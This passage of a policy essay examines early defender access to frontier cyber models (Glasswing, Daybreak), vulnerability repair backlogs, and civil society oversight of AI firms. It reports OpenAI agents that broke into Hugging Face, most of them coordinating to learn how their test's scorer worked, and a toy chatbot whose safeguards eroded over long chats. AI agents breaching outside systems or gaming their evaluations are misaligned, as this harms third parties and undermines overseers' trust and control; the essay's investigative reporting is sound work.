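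Funding also has limits. Some volunteers have full-time jobs and don't want another employer, and reporting duties attached to a grant could use up the time the grant was meant to free. It may be easier to pay a second person to check reports and review changes, so that the volunteer can keep working on the parts she enjoys. That person would need months to learn the code and earn the volunteer's trust, and the volunteer would have good reason to verify the newcomer's identity.

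## Early access to powerful models for defenders

Volunteer software maintainers and small water companies would benefit from learning about flaws in their systems before attackers can easily find them. A frontier developer can help by giving defenders access to a powerful model before releasing it to everyone else. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. She defines it as the gap between frontier models and widely available ones, a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

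Toner was replying to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely. Like Bernardi and colleagues, she argues that governments can't contain a given capability for long, because it gets cheaper every year. She imagines a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, so inspectors start with a few enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with uranium as a physical bottleneck.

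Early access selects users by what they protect. In a staged public release, a developer widens access step by step, and an early customer could be anyone, including a criminal. Early access also differs from a permanent restriction because its supporters expect the capability to spread. It combines two approaches that Bernardi and colleagues treat as complements, since holding back the model limits the capability's spread and the repairs defenders make in the meantime are a form of adaptation. If defenders don't use the time to make those repairs, early access only delays the spread.

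Toner would use the buffer for much more than AI tools. Her examples include training the people who operate infrastructure, planning how to recover from a large attack, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying the release of openly available equivalents, and forecasting a capability earlier so that preparation can start before it arrives.

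### Four premises and a deadline

Early access protects people only if defenders get a long enough head start and use it to find and repair the important flaws. The protection also has to reach the organisations that need it.

AISI estimated that open-weight models match the cyber capabilities of closed models after four to seven months. If that lag holds, an operator that gets access to a closed model on the first day and repairs its systems in one month will finish before a comparable open-weight model arrives, while one that needs nine months will be exposed for two to five months.

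| Operator | Protected after | Exposed if the open model takes 4 months | Exposed if it takes 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs in one month | 1 month | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Repairs in nine months | 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Repairs in nine months, but gets access two months late | 11 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Repairs in nine months, but starts three months early because of a forecast | 6 months | 2 months | Not exposed |

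The calculation assumes that attackers have to wait for an open-weight model, but a foreign state with its own strong model doesn't have to, nor does a criminal who gets around a closed model's safeguards. Toner also warns that a newly discovered technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She doesn't expect the approach to be enough if several dangerous capabilities arrive at once, and she doesn't offer it as a defence against AI systems that escape human control.

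### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the best-documented early-access programme for defenders on 7 April 2026. It had concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it gave the model to selected defenders and kept it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

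The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. By 22 May, when Anthropic published its first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

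On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covered industries that were poorly represented in the first, including power, water and health care. Those industries therefore started about eight weeks after the first group, much like the operator in the third row of the table. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

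In August, Anthropic began offering defenders the results of scans by its newer Mythos 5 model without direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). It also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. Defenders who only receive results have less opportunity to misuse the model, but they can't use it to investigate their own suspicions.

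Anthropic announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) that Glasswing would merge with a programme for vetted security professionals. The merged programme has three tiers. The entry conditions below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

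| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Entry conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Identity check and a subscription; an answer within days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised attacks on the applicant's own or a client's systems | Organisations only | Business verification and secure logins; review may take weeks |
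| Specialized Access | Also tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and flight control | A small group, including existing Glasswing members | Review with the US government |

The access tier greatly affects what the model will do. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated attack tasks, five times each. Its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts for ordinary users, while the model completed four under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access. A hospital may not need Red Team Access if it only wants to check its own code, but it probably does if it wants to know whether an intruder could get from its website to its patient records.

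### From found flaws to repaired ones

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of its own work on open-source software, separate from what partners find in their code. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the first figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
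| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the backlog also grew. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, even if Anthropic sent no more. That estimate probably overstates the problem, since some reports are duplicates or describe bugs that maintainers will reasonably leave alone, and Anthropic misses some repairs. However, a flaw counts as patched once a maintainer releases a fix, so the water company may still be running the old version.

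Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This average presumably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Repair goes faster when a company owns the code and employs people to fix it. Businesses used a different Anthropic product, Claude Security, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But large companies have backlogs too. By October, Glasswing partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, and Anthropic's open-source scans had added about 5,500, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the total. The share of flaws repaired may be higher, because one patch can close several flaws, and the partner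 data came from only 33 organisations.

Outside critics report even fewer repairs. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) led with that figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, but the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, and Garrity traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low. Still, outsiders can't use the ledger to check the other 412 repairs that the dashboard counts. Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking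 people to trust it without releasing details.

It is also unclear how many of the flaws are important. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed from Anthropic's open-source scans, but a real flaw can be trivial. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. When Anthropic's free scanner sent 34 reports to curl, the maintainers decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws. That could mean most of the flaws matter little, or that defenders fixed them before attackers could use them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic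 sells the model, so each has a commercial interest in how these numbers are interpreted.

Other researchers are finding the same flaws as Anthropic. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that one model is increasingly likely to find what another has found, so secrecy no longer protects users for months. A maintainer who needs 40 days for a repair would have met the old deadline but will miss the new one. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and it includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can.

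Defenders can therefore have much less time to fix a single flaw than they have before attackers get equally capable models. Open-weight models might take seven months to match Mythos Preview overall, but a weaker model or a person could find a particular flaw within a week.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. It began with models that preceded GPT-6 Astra, though people often connect it with Astra. OpenAI introduced two tiers on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), days after it had slowed Astra's development because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Much as Toner does, OpenAI argues that attackers will use AI at greater speed and scale as the capabilities spread, so defenders should get them first.

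OpenAI's Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders, who can use it to scan their code. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained for security work such as finding unknown flaws and testing whether an attack on them works (Engadget, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). CyberScoop reports that in OpenAI's own test of complex hacking requests, the ordinary Sol model completed 1.5% and the Cyber version 95%. Both tiers admit only vetted users and organisations (McCann, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*).

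OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for state and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. These recipients are closer to the organisations in the weakest position than Glasswing's first partners were. But subsidised access helps only if recipients can act on what they find. If a town's water company receives $50,000 of free scanning but has nobody to install the repairs, it will learn of more problems without being able to fix them. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a count of repairs like Anthropic's, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

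### When the state pays for the tools

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA and ARPA-H ran from 2023 to 2025, took a different approach. Teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help, and the winner received $4 million. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, so a hospital in Kenya can download one without asking permission.

A far larger share of flaws was repaired in the final (43 of 54 planted flaws) than among the reported flaws (629 of 5,087), but the comparison is unfair because the contest's organisers checked the repairs, whereas Anthropic depends on busy volunteers to accept its repairs. The contestants also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for them. This result is more relevant, though small, and those patches still needed a maintainer's approval.

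Public funding solves the problem of who gets access, but defenders lose their head start because attackers can download the same tools on the same day. This matters less for a tool that mainly repairs code than for one that builds attacks, and a government could give defenders a few weeks with a tool before releasing it. The open tools also rely on language models, many of them commercial. If a model developer's filters block security work for unverified users, a hospital may have the tool but still need the developer's approval to run it well.

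| | Glasswing | Daybreak | AI Cyber Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the defenders | Anthropic, with some US government involvement | OpenAI | Nobody, after the tools' release |
| Support | $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations at launch | $1 billion in subsidised access | Government prizes |
| What defenders get | A restricted model, or its findings | Restricted models, or products that use them | Open-source tools |
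| Head start over attackers | Yes | Yes | Little or none |

The dollar figures aren't comparable. Credits and subsidised access cost a developer less than their list price, while a prize is cash.

### Who gets in and who waits

Early access can give a partner a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one. Glasswing's launch partners include the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller competitors did not have access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI invites security firms to build its models into products they sell. A hospital will reasonably prefer the product with the better model, and may stay with that vendor after competitors catch up. The developers reply that defenders already use these products, so giving security companies access is the fastest way to reach them. This is a good reason to admit security companies, but it doesn't justify limiting access to a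 few of them.

Secrecy would increase the advantage. In May 2026 US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic changed its terms to let partners share key information outside the programme (Quartz, 2026). The change helps small competitors learn about flaws, but they still can't use the same model to find more themselves.

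Giving more organisations access makes it more likely that an outsider will get in. If each organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider use its account, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and misalignment, but considers wide access for defenders crucial. OpenAI and Anthropic both vet users, and Anthropic generally requires customers to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. A developer can also cancel a stolen login, which it can't do with stolen weights.

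An attacker might gain more from stealing a list of unreported software flaws than from getting access to a powerful model. In November, Anthropic had about 33,000 candidate flaws that it hadn't yet reported to maintainers. Many may be duplicates or mistakes, but anyone who stole the list wouldn't need a powerful model to find the real ones. Holding back reports to avoid overloading maintainers therefore also creates a security risk.

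Small firms and poorer countries have mostly had to wait. By June, Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others use, and estimated that for most of the June group, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access. For example, Anthropic's scans found a serious flaw in DHIS2, an open-source health information system that many low-income countries use. Their health ministries can benefit from a repair without joining the programme, if they install it.

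The same rule leaves out a small country's tax system, which no other country uses and no large vendor maintains. Defense Access may now help, because small security firms and infrastructure operators can apply and Anthropic aims to answer within days. Individual researchers are still ineligible for Red Team Access, which could matter in countries with few security companies to hire.

All of these choices face the objection that private companies are deciding whom to protect. Somebody has to choose while access is limited, and Anthropic knows its model better than anyone else. But it also sells the model, and nobody elected it to rank a British hospital against an American bank. The US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access, which adds some public accountability, though mainly to Americans. Foreign defenders had already learned from the suspension of Mythos 5 in June that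 the US government could cut off their access.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over this kind of work. It could publish its selection criteria, hear appeals and reserve places for countries without a large technology industry. It would need authority to decide who gets access to the models, which the developers and the US government currently control.

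## What civil society contributes

An independent body that decides who gets early access to powerful models would need members who work for neither a developer nor a government. Many would come from charities, unions, consumer groups and research nonprofits. These organisations already notice harm, help the people affected, check companies' claims, represent people in rule-making, and teach the public. Firms and governments do some of this work too, but both have incentives to do it badly.

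| Function | Why a firm may do it badly | Why a government may do it badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing harm | It sees only its own customers, and a discovery may cost it sales | Inspectors look for the hazards that existing rules name |
| Checking claims | It would be judging its own product | It may lack the skills, or depend on the company for other work |
| Helping those harmed | Every payment is a loss, and a lawyer could quote an apology in court | Fines usually go to the treasury, not to victims |
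| Representing people in rule-making | It answers to its shareholders | Officials hear most from whoever can afford to attend |
| Public education | A course can turn into an advertisement | People who distrust the government may ignore its advice |

### Noticing harm

A harm can be common across an industry and still look rare to each company. Suppose 50 firms sell AI toys and each gets two complaints a year about frightening conversations. Each firm may treat its two as flukes. A consumer group that hears from a tenth of those parents gets ten complaints and can see a pattern.

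In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several AI toys in long conversations for *Trouble in Toyland*, its yearly survey of dangerous toys. One was Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. It told the testers where to find matches and how to light them, and it discussed sex in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on, so an inspector who asked only a few questions might have passed it.

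FoloToy stopped selling its toys within days, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. The toys were back on sale before the end of the month, after what FoloToy described as a safety review. PIRG had tested only a handful of toys, couldn't say how often a child would hear such things, and had no power to order a recall. Its warning worked quickly because OpenAI could withdraw the model, which nobody could have done if the toys had run on a downloaded open-weight model.

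### Independent evaluators inside a company

Outsiders can test a toy by buying one, but to find out why a developer's unreleased model misbehaved, they need records that only the developer has, and the developer can usually refuse to share them.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, got such records in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms and findings. The three investigators took no payment. On 29 July they had agreed seven questions with OpenAI, including one that OpenAI asked them to add. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover.

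They asked for data and interviewed nine researchers, but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI first gave them about 285 agent transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more, until they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used to coordinate.

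They also tested whether important transcripts were missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had held back agents responsible for a tenth of the messages, the chance of none of those messages appearing in the sample would have been 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The test still depended on OpenAI's copy of the board being complete.

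The investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which was aimed mainly at learning how their test's automated scorer worked. It did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or OpenAI's plans to prevent another, the topics that Hugging Face's customers might have cared about most. METR wants fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. These would need deep access and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

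Another weakness was that Wijk and colleagues had so much data that they had to give much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol agents had also taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several of Sol's errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A model from another developer would have been safer, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor.

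OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers kept the right to describe the terms they worked under, and they stated at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they had not flagged. One flagged redaction concerns how the main model was trained and used.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that gave the evaluators better terms. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

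| | METR and Redwood, August 2026 | Apollo, agreement of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Six days on site | A team of six for four months |
| Subject | Seven questions about one incident | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| What OpenAI may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
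| What the evaluators may say about removals | Whether they were important | How they affect the conclusions |

Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. That seems a fair compromise, because readers will at least know where to be suspicious. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

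OpenAI also chose the four organisations. An evaluator that hopes to be invited again has a reason to phrase its criticism gently, even if nobody asks it to. Companies that don't admit outside evaluators avoid this criticism altogether, so a reader who compared only published investigations could conclude that the most open company was the most dangerous.

### Grading companies from the outside

Public ratings cover companies whether or not they cooperate. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine AI companies on evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and protection for whistleblowers. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute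 converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the institute's survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
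| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps directly, because it fills gaps in the evidence and is itself one of the indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh when it didn't reply for the first time since the original edition. Like Simons and colleagues in their study of Microsoft, the institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

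Small differences in the grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score was 0.02 below the boundary. If four reviewers graded a domain, a B instead of a C+ from one of them would have kept OpenAI's overall grade at C+. The dates of the grades also matter, since OpenAI came top in risk assessment five weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The institute also campaigns on AI. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the institute organised. One reviewer founded Encode, a youth group that had supported a court challenge to OpenAI's restructuring. These links don't make the grades wrong, but a buyer comparing suppliers would do better to read the published evidence on a particular question than to rely on the overall letter grade.

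The index has had more effect on disclosure than on conduct. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five companies had answered the survey for the first time, which gave the public new information. Yet by summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A company may accept bad publicity if pausing would mean losing its lead.

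### What litigants and unions have won

Injured people mostly need a lawyer to get compensation, because bad publicity doesn't provide it. Bereaved families have brought a growing number of lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm.

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his death.

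The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but they weren't the only pressure. Consumer groups had complained about chatbots posing as therapists, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about how their chatbots affect children. The settlements gave the families an outcome without years of hearings, but the terms are secret and no court decided whether the product was defective, so the next family to sue has to start almost from the beginning.

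Unions can act before harm occurs. American video-game performers went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and stayed out until June 2025. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, then won a contract that requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica and to disclose how they will use it. The contract also lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. About 95% of the members who voted approved the contract.

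A union contract also lets workers enforce the protections they have negotiated. At the news organisation Politico, the union agreement required 60 days' notice of certain new uses of AI, and human oversight when AI gathers news. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that management had broken the agreement with two AI products, one that wrote live summaries of political events and one that generated reports for subscribers.

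Collective bargaining reaches only some workers. About one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and a firm's union doesn't include the young people the firm never hires. Laws could cover the others, but unions have had less success with legislation. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill, backed by the state's labour federation, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Job applicants have made some progress in court. In May 2025 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* let the age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, who could hardly have afforded to sue separately.

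### Seats at the table in Brussels

Civil society tried to shape rules for developers when the European Union drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of such models, and the code spells out how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Drafting began in September 2024 in four working groups chaired by experts, with nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*).

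With so many participants, an invitation doesn't guarantee a chance to be heard. If 1,000 people shared a two-hour meeting equally, each would speak for about seven seconds. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, found that civil society groups could often respond only with emojis on an online platform, while Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* calls this "Potemkin participation". Nemitz and Oueslati likewise object that the European Commission gave a few leading American companies special access near the end of the process.

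The campaigners also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies that the Commission had hired to help write the code, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a letter in which the American government also put pressure on the Commission.

The third draft of the EU's AI code of practice moved the risks of child sexual abuse material, fake intimate images and violations of fundamental rights into an appendix of voluntary measures. Participants protested in an open letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The final code, published in July 2025, partly addressed their objections. Signatories must always assess four risks (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and must consider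 fundamental rights when looking for others. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, told the IAPP that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, while developers had obtained "important concessions". The human rights group WITNESS called the result a significant step but still objected to closed-door talks with industry.

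Industry had the opposite complaint. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" from groups "led by members of civil society". Complaints from both sides don't show that the code was balanced, because each side has a reason to complain whatever the outcome.

A better defence of the Commission is that a voluntary code needs signatures. Under the AI Act, the AI Office may encourage many groups to help draft the code, but those it may invite to adhere to it are developers, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). Developers know which measures are practical, and they can refuse to sign, as Meta did. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. This justifies asking developers what they would accept, but it doesn't justify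 doing so in private. The Commission could have published minutes and given critics time to respond.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the drafting process as inclusive but found the pace and technical detail hard to manage. A developer can assign a team of lawyers to each draft, while a children's charity may have one policy officer for all its European work. Paying for that officer's time, or for a technical adviser shared by several charities, might help more than inviting another hundred participants.

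### Teaching people what to watch for

Public education is cheap and can reach people whom no lawsuit or contract protects, but its effects tend to be small. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, mostly university researchers working with a Google unit, showed short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. When tested within a day, viewers were about five percentage points better than other users at recognising a technique. This is a useful gain for a clip that costs a few pence to show, but it isn't evidence that viewers could resist a scam months later.

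Training can also make people distrust honest messages. Suppose a pensioner gets 100 messages from strangers and companies, five of them scams. Before a course, she believes two of the scams and ignores five honest messages. Afterwards, she believes one scam but ignores 20 honest messages, including her bank's warning about a real theft. A test that used only scams would make the course look like a success. Good courses therefore teach people a way to check a message, such as calling the number on the back of their bank card, which works no matter how convincing the fake is.

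In May 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI. Two of its four grants went to a training programme for older people run by the American charity AARP, and to International IDEA, which advises election officials. The other two went to organisations that Microsoft had helped to found: the Partnership on AI, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops labels showing where an image came from.

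### Who pays, and what they can influence

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, now works on a different scale. Its $25 billion commitment is only partly for resilience, according to its own pages. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* describes it as a commitment to "curing diseases and AI resilience", and Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides it between resilience and life sciences. Neither gives the split or a deadline.

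Zaremba reported that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The money will fund work on biosecurity, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, Societal Resilience Fund | $2 million | Education about AI |
| OpenAI, research grants of August 2026 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | 14 projects on economic opportunity and social resilience |
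| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund of 2026 | $50 million | 163 American nonprofits |
| OpenAI Foundation, first resilience grants | Over $130 million | The four areas above |
| OpenAI Foundation, long-term commitment | $25 billion, split unpublished | Resilience and life sciences |
| Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations | $500 million over five years | Public-interest work on AI |

The research grants average about $71,000 in cash per project, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). The 163 nonprofits can spend their money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products, or any AI, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The nonprofits' terms are good because they give the donor less influence over how the money is used.

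The Foundation has a conflict of interest because its wealth depends on OpenAI's value. At the end of 2025 its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If a grantee's research lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.67 billion, about 13 times its first resilience grants. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation, and Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI. The Foundation plans to support independent testing of AI models, so evaluators could take money from the body that controls a company they test.

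Because it controls OpenAI, the Foundation could also tell the company to accept an evaluator or delay a release, which other donors cannot do. Whether it would do so against the company's commercial interest is unclear. So far it has spent little compared with its assets. It awarded $41 million in 2025, though it acquired most of its stake only that October. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

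Humanity AI is the largest pool of money from outside the industry. Its members include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, whose wealth doesn't depend on a single AI company, though large endowments commonly hold some technology shares. Other funders are harder to separate from the industry. The Rockefeller Foundation has a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to improve city services. Coefficient Giving, one of the biggest funders of AI safety research, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic.

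A grantee can protect itself by raising money from more donors. If an evaluator with ten employees gets 60% of its income from one donor and loses that grant over a critical report, it has to lay off six people. With ten equal donors, losing one would mean laying off one person. Finding ten donors takes time away from testing, and small groups can rarely do it, but they could at least ask for several years' funding at once and publish the terms.

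### Mandate and power

A common objection to this work is that nobody elected the people who do it. SAG-AFTRA's members voted on their contract, but parents didn't choose PIRG, and Europeans didn't choose the charities that wrote to the Commission. A mandate matters little for noticing and checking, since anyone can buy the bear and ask it about matches, and any reader can judge METR's sampling. It matters much more when a group claims to know what the public wants. For example, a children's charity and a civil liberties group may disagree about age checks for chatbots, and both may claim to speak for teenagers. Officials should then ask how many people each group consulted and who funds it, and they should ask companies the same questions.

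The other objection, that warnings change little without legal power, fits the company ratings. Developers weakened their pledges to pause despite four editions of the index. But PIRG got a toy withdrawn within days without going to court, because its warning reached a supplier that could act and had a reputation to protect. When the company at fault is also the one that would have to act, outsiders usually need something they can enforce, such as a contract or a right to sue. Someone also has to enforce it. Politico's promise of 60 days' notice would have meant little without a journalists' union to bring the complaint.

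## Sharing warnings and incident reports

PIRG published its warning about the toy bear because publishing warnings is its job. A company that finds a fault in its own AI system has much less reason to tell anyone, even though others may need the warning more. The company can usually protect itself once it understands the fault, but others whose systems have the same fault remain exposed.

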